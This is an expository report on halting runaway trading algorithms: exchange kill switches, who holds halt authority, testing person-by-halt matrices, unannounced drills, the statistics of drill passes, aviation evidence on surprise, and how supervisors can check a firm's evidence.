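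The exchange does not offer halts by strategy. If the invented firm runs all ten strategies through one session, the exchange's smallest halt stops all ten. If each strategy has its own session, staff can stop one without stopping the others, but stopping three takes three instructions.

A clearing firm's kill may also stop less trading than the trading firm expects. CME Group runs several exchanges, and a trading firm can use different clearing firms for different exchanges. Each clearing firm's kill stops trading only where it clears for the trading firm, so someone who wants to stop everything this way has to phone each one.

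The kill switch leaves mass quotes in the market, which is a serious problem for a firm that quotes options prices. Other traders can still trade against the quotes, but the firm can't send its usual hedging orders. The exchange still accepts a message cancelling all of a firm's quotes, according to CME Group's *Message Impact*. Staff with the right permission can also cancel quotes in FirmSoft, a separate CME Group tool that shows a firm's working orders. Such a firm's written procedure should therefore have two steps, using the kill switch and cancelling the quotes.

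The *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* split the kill switch into three actions: cancelling orders waiting for an auction, cancelling all other waiting orders, and blocking new ones. Staff therefore have to remember to block new orders as well as cancel waiting ones.

Venues can start a halt themselves. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), written for its BrokerTec trading platform, allows the customer, the venue, the clearing house or a regulator to initiate a kill. But the venue knows the least about what a firm is trying to do. Flanagan (2012) reported in *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* that when US exchanges introduced kill switches after the Knight disaster, critics doubted that an exchange could tell a runaway algorithm from one that simply had many orders to send. They also expected exchanges to set the limits too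 high to be useful, or to act too slowly. These are good reasons for a firm not to rely on the venue's switch in place of its own.

### When the connection drops

CME Group's cancel-on-disconnect service partially halts a firm's trading when the firm loses its connection to the exchange. The exchange expects regular messages from the firm. If none arrives within an interval the firm has chosen, the exchange sends a test message. If it still receives nothing by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the firm's orders. With a 30-second interval, this takes about a minute, during which other traders can still trade against the orders.

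Pulling out a cable is a poor kill switch because, if the firm has a backup connection, the exchange moves the session to it and cancels nothing. Logging out properly doesn't cancel orders either, so someone who shuts the system down correctly may leave every order in the market.

The service is on by default for new sessions, but it covers only registered combinations of session and trader. It also fails during the period before the market opens when the exchange does not allow cancellations. CME Group tells customers who lose their connection to phone or log in to check what happened to their orders.

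FIA wants the service to remain optional because automatic cancellation can increase risk. For example, a firm that has bought shares might have a sell order waiting in the market to close the position. If its connection drops and the exchange cancels that order, the firm is left holding the shares with no way to trade.

### Rented algorithms and borrowed connections

A firm that rents an algorithm from a software company may find that only the software company can stop it. To prevent this, ESMA expects outsourcing agreements to let the firm suspend or terminate the trading unconditionally, without the provider's "consent or intervention".

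The second of those words rules out a common compromise, in which the provider promises by contract to stop the algorithm when the firm asks, for example within a minute of a phone call. The provider has then agreed to the halt in advance, but the firm still depends on someone answering the phone. ESMA lets firms rely on contracts for some technical requirements that they can't meet themselves, but it makes no such allowance for suspending the algorithm.

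If the rented algorithm sends its orders through the firm's own gateway, the firm can block them there. If it runs on the provider's servers and connects directly to the venue, the firm needs a control at its broker or at the venue. A simple test is to ask the firm to stop the algorithm without contacting the provider.

Brokers need similar independence from their clients. When a client has direct electronic access, ESMA expects only the broker to have authority to set and change the limits on the client's orders, even if the broker uses tools from the venue or another company. These controls must be separate from the client's own. As under the US Market Access Rule, a client can't raise the broker's limit to try to win back its losses.

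FIA likewise says that a client should not be able to override a broker's kill switch. At CME Group, a trading firm can see a kill that its clearing firm has placed, but neither firm can lift the other's. Either firm can stop trading alone, but trading resumes only after each has lifted any kill it placed.

### The four parts of halt authority

To halt trading in an emergency, a person must have permission and working access, know the procedure, and feel free to act. A firm can test each of these four requirements separately.

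A reviewer who reads the written permission to halt trading should find the name of the person or post, a list of what they may halt and a statement that they may do it alone. "Senior management may suspend trading" is too vague, because someone on the night shift can't tell whether it includes them.

For algorithmic trading, the PRA (2018) expects each firm it supervises to assign ownership of its kill switch and keep an inventory showing who may change each control's settings. It also expects risk staff to have the authority to restrict trading, which goes beyond the authority to challenge in RTS 6.

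The test of a person's credentials is whether they can log in and halt something. According to CME Group's *Risk Management Tools*, the clearing firm's administrator authorises each user's login. The trading firm's policy can therefore name someone whom the clearing firm has never authorised.

Some risk officers have permission to halt trading but no direct access to the trading desk's systems. In that case, the PRA expects a policy stating who will change the controls on their instruction. The firm then has to test both the officer and that person, because the halt fails if either is unavailable.

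The test of whether someone knows the halt procedure is to watch them carry it out without help and time them. Small details can cause long delays. The kill switch form on Cboe's US futures exchange requires an Operator ID, according to Cboe's *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)*, and someone who has never used the form may not know where to find the ID. The PRA expects firms to assess their kill switches periodically, including how quickly the procedure works, which is more than RTS 6 explicitly requires.

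Freedom to halt trading is the hardest part to test, because a person told to do it in a drill has nothing to fear from doing it. Records of past halts are better evidence. They can show who halted trading, whether that person phoned a superior first, and how the firm treated them afterwards.

A reviewer can also ask the person on duty and their manager, separately, whether that person would need to call anyone before halting the firm's most profitable strategy. If the manager says no and the employee says yes, the employee will probably call first.

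### Testing 72 pairs

The invented firm has six authorised people and 12 possible halts: one for each of its ten strategies and a firm-wide halt at each of its two venues. That makes 72 pairs of person and halt. Four people work the first seven hours of the trading day, and the other two work the night shift, the last seven hours.

The firm tests every pair. To pass, a person must block new orders and cancel open ones using their own login and usual equipment. An independent record, such as a drop copy, must confirm the result. A strategy halt must work at both venues.

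| Person | Strategies 1–9 | Strategy 10 | Firm-wide, venue A | Firm-wide, venue B | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of trading (day) | 9 of 9 | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | 11 of 12 |
| First day trader | 9 of 9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 12 of 12 |
| Second day trader | 9 of 9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 12 of 12 |
| Day risk officer | 9 of 9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 12 of 12 |
| Night trader | 9 of 9 | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | 11 of 12 |
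| Night risk officer | 9 of 9 | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | 11 of 12 |

The firm passes 69 of the 72 tests, or 96%, but the three failures are not equally serious.

The head of trading's login at venue B had expired. The access list still included their name, so nobody would have found the problem by reading the list. Three colleagues on the same shift can halt trading there, so the expired login matters only when the head of trading is covering alone.

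Strategy 10 is a bigger problem. The firm launched it last month and gave only the day shift access to its controls, so for 1,750 of its 3,500 trading hours a year, nobody on duty can halt it separately. The night staff could use the firm-wide halts, but they might hesitate because that would also stop nine healthy strategies.

Because the overall pass rate doesn't show this gap, the firm should instead report, for each halt, the smallest number of people on any shift who can perform it. For strategy 10 that number is zero. The firm can then compare the matrix with its roster to find days, such as public holidays, when a halt depends on one person or nobody.

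A firm should test its own kill button on each type of connection it uses, because the button may work on one and fail on another. On NYSE's equities markets, a session that a firm has set up for direct market access rejects every bulk cancellation, according to NYSE (2025). If the button works by sending a bulk cancellation, it could pass a test on an ordinary session and fail on that one.

Results also go out of date, sometimes because of changes outside the firm. NYSE changed its rules on floor brokers' use of risk controls in 2025, and members and floor brokers have since asked for floor brokers to be allowed to set controls on a member's behalf again, according to NYSE. A firm that had relied on its floor broker to set these controls would have needed to update its matrix.

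The matrix covers the first three parts of halt authority but not freedom to act. It also doesn't show whether anyone would notice the fault, and testing that requires a drill.

### The case against an easy halt

A halt can leave the firm with more risk than it had before. Suppose the invented firm owns $12 million of a stock bought at venue A and has sold the same amount short at venue B. It is hedged, because gains on one position offset losses on the other. The firm starts closing both positions, but staff halt trading after it has sold its shares and before it has bought back any of the short position. It is left with a $12 million short position and would lose $240,000 if the price rose by 2%.

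An automatic block on a firm can also hurt other investors. NYSE assigns each designated market maker particular stocks in which to help keep trading orderly, including at auctions. Under NYSE's rules, a blocked market maker can't run an auction that includes its own orders until the exchange reinstates it. The auction can still go ahead without those orders, but there may be fewer buyers or sellers.

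A broad technical shutdown can also disable the tools that staff need afterwards. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* notes that trading, settlement and risk systems may share infrastructure, so shutting down a data centre could interrupt all of them. A targeted shutdown is more proportionate but harder to carry out.

If false alarms lead staff to halt a healthy strategy every week, the firm loses money and managers start to question every halt. Staff know this, so they may wait until they are sure something is wrong.

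These arguments are strong against using a firm-wide halt for every problem but much weaker against narrower halts. A firm can stop one strategy, one product or one side of the market. CME Group's *Block and Unblock Order Entry* describes blocking an account's buy or sell orders in particular groups of products. If a faulty strategy has bought too much, the firm can block further purchases and still sell what it has.

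A reduce-only mode is more precise because it accepts only orders that bring the firm's position closer to zero. A block on purchases would let a faulty strategy sell everything and then keep selling, whereas a reduce-only mode would stop it at zero. But this works only if the system has an accurate record of the firm's position. An algorithm that fails to record its own sales, as happened at one of the firms the Chicago Fed researchers interviewed, could defeat it. The mode should also use the firm's combined position across venues. In the hedged example, selling the shares at venue A would seem to reduce risk there while leaving the firm exposed at venue B.

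Firms can also agree on triggers in advance. The PRA expects the kill-switch procedure to set out the factors to consider when deciding whether to stop trading. The invented firm's rule might be to halt a strategy if its order rate exceeds three times its normal peak and the trader can't explain why within 15 seconds. The person on duty then has to check two facts, which is much easier than judging what the strategy is trying to do.

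A firm that sets a daily credit limit at NYSE chooses beforehand whether a breach will automatically trigger a notification, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel most waiting ones. If its clearing firm sets the same limit but chooses a different response, NYSE applies the stricter one.

No list of triggers covers every fault, so staff also need permission to halt on suspicion. They can roughly calculate how much suspicion is enough. The faulty strategy that buys $2 million a second adds $120 million to its position in a minute, which costs $600,000 if the price then falls by 0.5%. Suppose a needless halt costs $30,000 and waiting a minute would settle whether the fault is real. Halting immediately is then cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault is above about 5%.

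At that threshold, 19 out of 20 halts would be needless, yet each would have been the right decision. Few managers would still think so after ten false alarms. The person on duty also has different incentives from the firm, because they would clearly be responsible for a needless halt, while the programmer may be blamed for losses from a fault. A trader whose bonus depends on the strategy's profits has another reason to wait.

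A no-blame rule is meant to correct this. Under it, the firm promises that nobody will lose pay or face discipline for halting trading in good faith. RTS 6 contains no such protection. The promise has little effect if bonuses still fall after a needless halt, so a reviewer should check pay decisions as well as the policy. The firm can still review each halt to improve its triggers and discipline anyone who halts trading for an improper reason.

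A firm's record of halts can help show whether its staff hesitate to halt trading. If the firm has had many alarms but no needless halts in five years, its staff may have excellent judgement, but more likely they wait until they are certain.

### Who may restart, and on what evidence?

It makes sense to let one person stop trading but require two to restart it. A needless halt usually costs less than restarting a system that is still faulty, and there is normally more time to think once trading has stopped. The second person should be independent of the trader, who may be eager to recover the day's losses.

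The PRA expects a firm's procedure to identify who has authority to order a restart, and expects every restart to require manual intervention. RTS 6 requires manual intervention to restart a system that an execution throttle has disabled. After some automatic blocks, NYSE won't let a firm send new orders until the firm consents and, if the firm has arranged it, its clearing firm consents too.

Exchange kill switches don't always enforce such rules. At CME Group, one of a trading firm's administrators can remove a kill that another has placed. If both a trader and a risk officer have this role, the trader can undo the risk officer's halt. At Cboe's US futures exchange, the block ends when the system restarts for the next trading segment, even if nobody has decided that trading should resume. Cboe says an earlier reset requires a call to the exchange's trade desk. A firm that uses either switch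 should add its own block that only people authorized to resume trading can lift.

Before restarting, those people should have evidence that:

- the firm has found the cause and either fixed it or switched off the faulty part
- the venue's records show no forgotten orders, and the firm's positions match those of its broker
- the strategy's own record of its orders and positions is correct, so that it doesn't try to complete trades it has already made
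- no old instructions are waiting in a queue for the connection to reopen.

Even undoing the latest software change can make the problem worse, as it did at Knight. If the fix is a material change to the trading systems, RTS 6 requires someone designated by senior management to review it first, however urgent the restart seems.

RTS 6 also requires firms to set limits on the value and number of a new algorithm's orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. Tight versions of those limits would be sensible after a restart. The invented firm could run the repaired strategy at one venue and a tenth of its normal size for an hour, with someone watching, before returning it to full size.

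Requiring two people can delay a restart. If the only person who can approve a restart at night is asleep, the strategy may stay off until morning while the firm holds a position it doesn't want. The night staff should therefore have separate permission to reduce that position by hand without restarting the algorithm.

The firm can use the same kind of matrix for restarts, but it should also ask people who are not authorised to restart a strategy to try, and confirm that they can't.

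## What can a drill prove?

When the invented firm tested its 72 pairings of a person with a halt, each person knew in advance which halt to perform and when. Staff would not have that warning in a real fault, so the firm also needs drills.

### Four kinds of drill

Firms use the word "drill" loosely for four different exercises, and only the last two require staff to detect and stop a simulated fault.

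The simplest drill is a tabletop exercise, a meeting where someone describes a fault and the participants explain what they would do. *Only a Drill*, a Risk.net article on an early industry exercise with 13 broker-dealers, calls it "essentially a theoretical discussion". It costs little and can reveal that two managers each expect the other to halt trading, which is roughly what went wrong between Mizuho and the Tokyo exchange. But it doesn't test whether participants would notice a fault or could stop trading.

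An automated software test creates a fault in a copy of the trading system, checks that an alert appears, sends the cancel command and counts the orders that remain.

In a simulation, the real staff use their usual screens, but the screens are connected to a copy of the system. The simulation can safely show them a $50 million position that is still growing. FIA wants exchanges to provide environments that work like the live market but where trades have no economic value, and a firm could run its simulation there. The copy may differ from the real system in small ways that matter. For example, a simulator with its own passwords might not reveal that the head of trading's login at venue B has expired.

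In an unannounced live exercise, the firm injects a fault into the live system during a normal shift, using small or dummy orders. It is the only one of the four drills that can test every link at once, and no other drill carries the risk of a mistake affecting the market.

| Kind of drill | Fault detected | Alarm reaches someone | Decision | Halt sent | Effect confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
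| Tabletop discussion | No | Only whether people know whom to call | Only what people say they would do | No | No |
| Automated software test | By software only | Only whether the message arrives | No | By software only | By software only |
| Simulation with the real staff | Yes, if nobody announces the fault | Yes, for people at their desks | Yes | On a copy | On a copy |
| Unannounced live exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the orders reach the venue |

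### Why a software test leaves out the people

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to test, before deploying an algorithm and away from live trading, that it can be switched off if necessary in stressed markets. FIA considers automated tests generally more effective than manual ones for simulating extreme events. A program can repeat a test thousands of times overnight under different conditions. Such a test might have found the bug that blocked Mizuho's cancellation, if it had included a newly listed share.

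A drill in which a program sends the cancel command would give the same result if the firm had nobody available to use the kill switch. It doesn't test whether a person would be at their desk, recognize that a burst of orders was a fault rather than a reaction to news, and halt trading even if that could reduce their bonus.

A software test of Citigroup's 284 alerts would have passed, even though the covering desk did nothing with them.

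If the invented firm's software cancels orders correctly 999 times in 1,000 but its staff miss one fault in five, the firm halts about 79.9% of faults. Perfect software would raise that to 80%.

### One drill from start to finish

The hypothetical firm wants to know whether its night shift could stop the looping strategy, which sends ten orders a second, each for 500 shares at $50. It decides to run an unannounced live drill.

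**The fault.** A temporary change makes the strategy repeatedly send an order for one share, instead of 500, to both venues. The orders are priced slightly below the market so that most of them wait in the order book. They carry the strategy's usual identifier, and its stop command applies to them. If a separate program sent them, they would keep coming even after staff had correctly halted the strategy.

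The firm's compliance staff must approve the drill's design, because entering orders while intending to cancel them can count as spoofing, a form of market manipulation. The firm should also be willing to have every order filled. If compliance or the venue objects, the firm's own gateway can intercept the orders while the screens show them as live, but the drill then doesn't test whether the venue cancels them.

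The head of risk approves the drill and a controller starts it. The compliance officer, the observer, one contact at the broker and one at each venue also know about it in advance. The night trader and night risk officer know that the firm runs such drills, but not when. Their manager doesn't know when either, because the manager might drop a hint or be the first person they phone.

**Safety limits.** If nobody reacts, the fault switches itself off after five minutes. By then it has sent 3,000 orders worth about $150,000 in total, which is the most the firm could end up buying. The controller can end the drill at any time, and the firm doesn't run drills when the market is opening or closing, or on days with major announcements.

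Staff must treat every fault as real until the controller gives an agreed code word. Otherwise, frequent drills could lead someone who sees a real fault to assume it's another exercise and wait for it to end.

In a drill, the firm collects the same timestamps as in a real fault. The start time is much easier to get, because the controller caused the fault and knows exactly when it began.

**Pass criteria.** At full size, the fault would buy $250,000 of stock a second if every order were filled. With a loss limit of $250,000 and a 0.5% fall in the price, the firm would have 200 seconds. It sets the target at 180, and the head of risk signs four criteria before the drill:

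- Someone on the shift identifies the fault without a hint.
- The last faulty order leaves the market within 180 seconds of the first.
- The other nine strategies keep trading.
- Staff check the venues' own records before they report that the halt has worked.

Each criterion has a yes-or-no answer. If the firm chose its criteria after the drill, someone would be tempted to argue that 190 seconds was close enough, or that the staff had done well given how confusing the situation was.

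**The observer.** The observer should not report to the head of trading and must not help the staff being tested. A stranger on the night shift would give the drill away, so the observer follows the screens and phone calls remotely. The observer can come from outside the firm. SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade body, hired Deloitte as an objective observer for one of its sector-wide exercises (SIFMA, 2015).

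Suppose an alert appears after five seconds. The night trader spends 90 seconds checking whether the strategy is reacting to news, then presses its stop button. New orders stop 100 seconds after the fault began, and the trader reports that everything is clear. But 40 orders are still waiting at venue B, because the button uses an old code for the firm's connection there. The night risk officer finds and cancels them after 250 seconds.

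The drill fails on both time and confirmation. It would have passed comfortably if the clock had stopped when the trader pressed the button.

The firm corrects the code and adds a count of open orders, taken from the venues' records, to the trader's screen. It then injects the same fault again to check the repair. A few weeks later it injects a different fault, such as a strategy that sells too much at venue B, because the night staff may have learned the answer to the first drill without learning to check the venues' records. The firm keeps the original failure on record even if both retests succeed.

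This drill's safety limits keep its orders to $50 each, which is too small to set off alarms based on the value of a position, so it tests only the alarms that count orders. It also doesn't show how the night trader would behave while watching the firm lose real money. A simulation can test the value-based alarms and recreate at least some of the pressure.

### How many passes are enough?

Suppose the firm repairs the fault and then passes every drill for a year. If *p* is the chance that staff fail any one drill, and the drills are independent, the chance of passing *n* in a row is:

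(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The higher the failure rate, the less likely an unbroken run of passes becomes. The usual convention is to reject any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the drills cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills passed without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
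|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

A team that passes twelve monthly drills could still miss as many as 22% of faults. That figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be close to zero.

At one drill a month, the firm would need almost five years to run 59 drills. By then some of the staff would have left and the software would have changed many times, so the early passes would be evidence about a different team and different software.

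Twelve drills also provide less evidence about any one shift or person. If the firm runs six by day and six by night, the limit for each shift is 39%. If each of its six authorised people passes two, the limit for each person is 78%.

One failure in 12 drills raises the upper confidence limit on the failure rate from 22% to 34%. To get the limit below 5%, the firm would then need 93 drills in total, with no further failures. This gives the firm a reason to write off a bad drill as a technical problem, or to let a successful retest replace it. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every drill the firm started, including any it abandoned.

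The firm can save some effort by testing the software thousands of times and keeping its scarce live drills for the links that depend on people. It can also run more simulations, which are cheaper and safer than live drills. But it shouldn't combine the results, for example by reporting 3,000 software tests and 12 drills as 3,012 passes.

All these figures depend on the assumptions that the drills are independent and that they resemble real faults, neither of which is likely to be quite true.

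If the same trader faces the same fault every month, the later passes mostly show that the trader remembers what to do. In the extreme case, 12 such passes provide no more evidence than one, and the limit goes back up to 95%. The firm also learns little about an ordinary night from an announced drill, because the trader is at the desk, alert and expecting a fault.

Suppose the firm's drills resemble only 60% of the faults that might happen. Twelve passes put an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate for those faults but give no evidence about the other 40%, which staff might miss every time. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is then 40% + (60% × 22%), or about 53%. Another 47 passes of the same kind would lower it only to 43%. The firm would learn much more from drills based on faults it hasn't tried before.

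### Pilots who know what is coming

Aviation has better evidence than finance on what drills can prove. Airline pilots must regularly pass checks on the type of aircraft they fly, while traders face no equivalent examination in halting a system. The pilots' checks use standardised scenarios, which makes the results fair and easy to compare but also lets pilots know roughly what to expect.

The NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether pilots who handle predictable emergencies well also handle unfamiliar ones well (described in Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies in the form they had practised. All 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies came in forms they had not met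 before, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

The formula above would put the failure rate below about 15% after 18 passes out of 18. That estimate would be correct for emergencies as practised but badly misleading for surprise emergencies. Casner thinks emergency drills tend to be too predictable because people know "exactly what's coming and when".

The change in form may have made those emergencies harder as well as less expected. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, separated difficulty from surprise by giving 20 pilots the same stall twice. A stall is a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The pilots had just practised recovering from several stalls, repeating one of the stalls until they got it right.

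The researchers warned the pilots about one of the two stalls. For the other, they told the pilots that they would be judging illusions of movement, then asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale placed away from the main displays just as the stall began. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall was a surprise, even though they had practised the procedure shortly before.

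The researchers had set four criteria for a correct recovery, such as switching off the automatic throttle at least two seconds before making any large control movement. A program used the simulator's data to check whether each criterion was met, so nobody had to judge whether a pilot had done well enough.

A trading firm could borrow this design by running similar faults with and without notice and comparing the response times. If the night shift takes 60 seconds to halt an announced fault and 150 seconds for a surprise one, the firm knows that its announced drills understate the shift's response time by about 90 seconds.

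Varied practice seems to reduce the problem. In another simulator experiment, ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a mixed order, often without knowing which was coming. Ten others practised the same kinds of failure in a predictable order, with full notice. All 20 then faced a surprise combination of failures. Nine pilots from the varied-practice group landed on the runway, compared with two from the other group. The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the practice, the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

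Surprise can also make people act too quickly. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, warns that startled pilots may drop a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. An extreme case was the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, the crew wrongly responded to an unexpected stall by pulling back on the controls, and overrode an automatic safety system. Knight's staff may have reacted similarly when they removed the newest code while the router was still trading.

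Surprise may affect traders at least as much as it affects pilots. Traders aren't in physical danger, and a fault on a screen is less startling than a falling aircraft, but pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers, and many traders have probably never rehearsed a halt.

A common examination for traders would be hard to design because each firm has its own systems and strategies, whereas thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft. But firms could still adopt the parts of the method that don't require everyone to use the same system, such as fixed criteria, scoring from logs and unexpected faults.

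### Have sector-wide exercises halted an algorithm?

The financial industry's large exercises mostly rehearse cyber attacks and disasters. The best known in the United States is Quantum Dawn, which SIFMA has run about every two years since 2011. The eighth, in November 2025, had about 1,000 participants, including over 100 financial institutions, according to SIFMA (2026).

The drill lasted three days and combined a tabletop exercise with discussions inside firms, expert panels and polls. Participants had to deal with a category 5 hurricane near New York, a severed transatlantic cable and a ransomware attack on a fictional clearing house. In the scenario, a foreign state claimed responsibility for cutting the cable and for the ransomware attack.

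Nearly two-thirds of them expressed high confidence that their organisation could respond to such a combination of crises. This measures how people feel, and Casner's pilots might have been just as confident after their first set of emergencies. The 2023 exercise produced similar evidence, which auditors would count only as inquiry. SIFMA (2024) reports that 98% of firms had response and recovery plans for losing a critical supplier, and that 80% said their plans could cope with an outage of 24 hours or more.

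In the 2025 exercise, only 35% of participants reported having emergency access credentials for essential staff, who might otherwise be unable to reach their offices in a regional disaster. SIFMA also advises firms to ask what they would do if their emergency plan relied on remote working and the emergency prevented it. If the invented firm's night risk officer can halt trading only from the office, or only from home, an emergency could leave the officer unable to halt it.

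SIFMA's report summarises all eight Quantum Dawn exercises and does not mention anyone halting a trading algorithm. Some exercises came fairly close. In 2015 the scenario included rolling attacks on stock exchanges that disrupted trading without closing the market. In 2017 participants spent a day on hands-on practice of their technical response to a cyber attack, using a simulated network. In 2025 the script had the main US clearing and settlement company disconnect the infected clearing house, so participants did not have to make that decision.

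In November 2018, the Bank of England held SIMEX18, an exercise in which staff at 29 major firms and market operators responded to an imaginary cyber attack, mostly through conference calls. The Bank's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) reports that when participants could no longer trust their systems, their willingness to suspend services "varied significantly". The Bank warned that such differences could affect the wider market and economy, and planned industry guidelines on controlled suspensions.

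Experienced firms facing the same scenario disagreed about when to stop, which suggests that the decision needs more practice. The report does not include how long any firm took to decide, but it does note that the industry agreed on public statements in under an hour. That may be quick for a statement, but Knight's entire malfunction lasted 45 minutes.

A 2024 exercise simulated a major infrastructure failure that required the whole UK financial sector to shut down and restart. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) announces the exercise but gives no results. Neither of the Bank's two accounts of the exercise mentions halting an algorithm.

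In November 2025, 38 clearing houses simultaneously practised handling the default of the same imaginary member, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026). Such a default might follow if nobody stopped a runaway trading system in time. The exercise could limit the damage after a trading firm fails, but it starts too late to test whether the firm's own staff could have prevented the failure.

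Exchanges mainly test technology. FIA describes conformance tests, in which a trading firm's system works through an exchange's script to show that it communicates correctly with the exchange. FIA also encourages firms to join exchange-sponsored tests of switching to back-up systems. Neither these tests nor India's monthly mock sessions require anyone to notice a runaway algorithm.

An exchange that already runs mock sessions could fairly easily add a drill for staff. It could ask each firm to let a strategy misbehave at an unannounced moment in the test market, then use the exchange's records to measure how long the firm took to remove the orders. The exchange would learn how its members compare, and each firm could check its own figures against the exchange's.

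The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), but the test concerns cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. A firm that wants to know whether its staff can stop its algorithms will therefore have to run its own drill.

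## How can someone outside the firm check the evidence?

A firm that runs its own drill also chooses the fault, the observer and the wording of the results. Supervisors, auditors, brokers and clients have to decide how much of the firm's evidence to accept and how much to check for themselves.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consulted on a draft report about AI. The draft calls for overseers with "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". *Shankar S independent response* replies that the draft still doesn't define the point at which an institution can show, rather than assert, that its oversight worked. Much of the evidence about automated trading has the same gap.

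### Six kinds of evidence

One way to rank evidence is to imagine a firm whose staff can't stop an algorithm and ask how easily the firm could still produce that evidence. The table lists the evidence from easiest to hardest to produce. The costs are rough estimates for someone reviewing the invented firm.

| Evidence | What it can hide | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Staff may not follow it, and the people it names may have left. | An hour's reading |
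| Self-assessment | The firm may leave out topics, or miss weaknesses it never looked for. | A day or two for the reviewer, and weeks for the firm |
| Attestation | The person who signed may not have checked anything. | Almost nothing for the reviewer |
| Logs | They omit faults that nobody detected, and rarely show why people acted as they did. | Several days, and someone able to match records from different systems |
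| Re-performed test | Staff know what to do and when, so it doesn't show whether they would notice a fault. | A day on site, and a short interruption to trading |
| Observed unannounced drill | It covers one fault, one shift and a few minutes. | Weeks of planning, and some risk to the market |

An attestation contains less information than a self-assessment. It ranks higher only because a senior person who has to sign it has a reason to find out whether it's true. A reviewer should ask what that person did before signing. If they did nothing, a detailed self-assessment is better evidence.

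Logs are weaker evidence than a drill, but a year of logs covers all 3,500 trading hours. They are most convincing when someone outside the firm keeps them. A reviewer who checks each incident in the firm's register against the logs can tell whether the firm described it correctly, but can't find incidents the firm left out. To find those, the reviewer has to start from records the firm doesn't control, such as the venues' lists of kill switch use, and look for each event in the register. If the venues recorded nine uses and the register lists only seven of them, the reviewer should ask about the other two first.

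Tests that cover only one system can miss problems. After Citigroup's $444 billion mistake in 2022, the PRA required an independent review, which found that the firm tested its algorithms one system at a time and had never followed an order through all of the systems. A reviewer who re-performs a halt should therefore follow it from the trader's screen to the venue's records.

A supervisor can get part of the benefit of a drill with much less effort, through a phone call of about ten minutes. RTS 6 requires that regulators be able to reach a firm's monitoring staff at all times, so a supervisor could call in the last hour of trading on a public holiday, ask who is on duty and which strategies are running, and then ask that person to stop one of the small ones. The firm would have to agree beforehand which strategies it can stop safely. The call would test both coverage and the authority to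 halt, but not detection.

### The FCA's review of ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The regulator read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, its validation report and the supporting documents. It then requested data and looked more closely at particular areas, partly through meetings.

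The FCA's method relies mostly on documents the firms wrote and on what their staff told the regulator. It's a sensible way to find missing policies and unclear responsibilities, but a poor way to find problems such as an expired login. The FCA does not report testing a halt or watching a drill at any of the firms.

The self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, and most firms understood their obligations well. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. But some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, including the training of compliance staff, and some firms were slow to fix the deficiencies they had identified.

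Three of the findings bear on whether people could stop an algorithm:

- At some firms, compliance staff had limited technical knowledge of algorithmic trading, which limited their ability to challenge it. At others they had very strong knowledge and challenged developers before an algorithm went live.
- In certain cases, firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls.
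- Most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some inventories did not name the people approved to operate each one.

If the records don't name the person responsible for an algorithm, a reviewer can't list the people and halts to test, and colleagues may waste time in an emergency finding out who that person is.

The UK supervisor, the FCA, can compare a firm's list with one outside record, its own register of algorithmic traders. The register held 1,575 people, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic traders* (2026). The FCA has reason to ask the firm about any name that appears in only one of them.

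The FCA used attestations at some of the firms to make sure they made progress. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, gives the number as two. The FCA attached its data request to the reply as an annex. Neither the reply itself nor the published review indicates whether the request covered drills or halts. The review contains no findings on kill switches or on how quickly staff stop a faulty algorithm. By September 2025 the FCA had sent no further data requests as part of its continuing work on these controls.

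Attestations are reasonable when a regulator wants a named person to finish a defined task, such as adding names to an inventory. They are less suitable for showing that a firm can stop its algorithms, as Knight's experience illustrates.

### What Knight's chief executive signed

The annual certification that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 was defective because it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the Market Access Rule, not that its controls and procedures complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive hadn't noticed it.

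With the correct wording, the certification would have been valid in form but still false. The chief executive believed that the controls complied, as did eight senior employees, who had signed their own certifications in a report containing a similar error. That August, the firm's order router ran out of control for 45 minutes.

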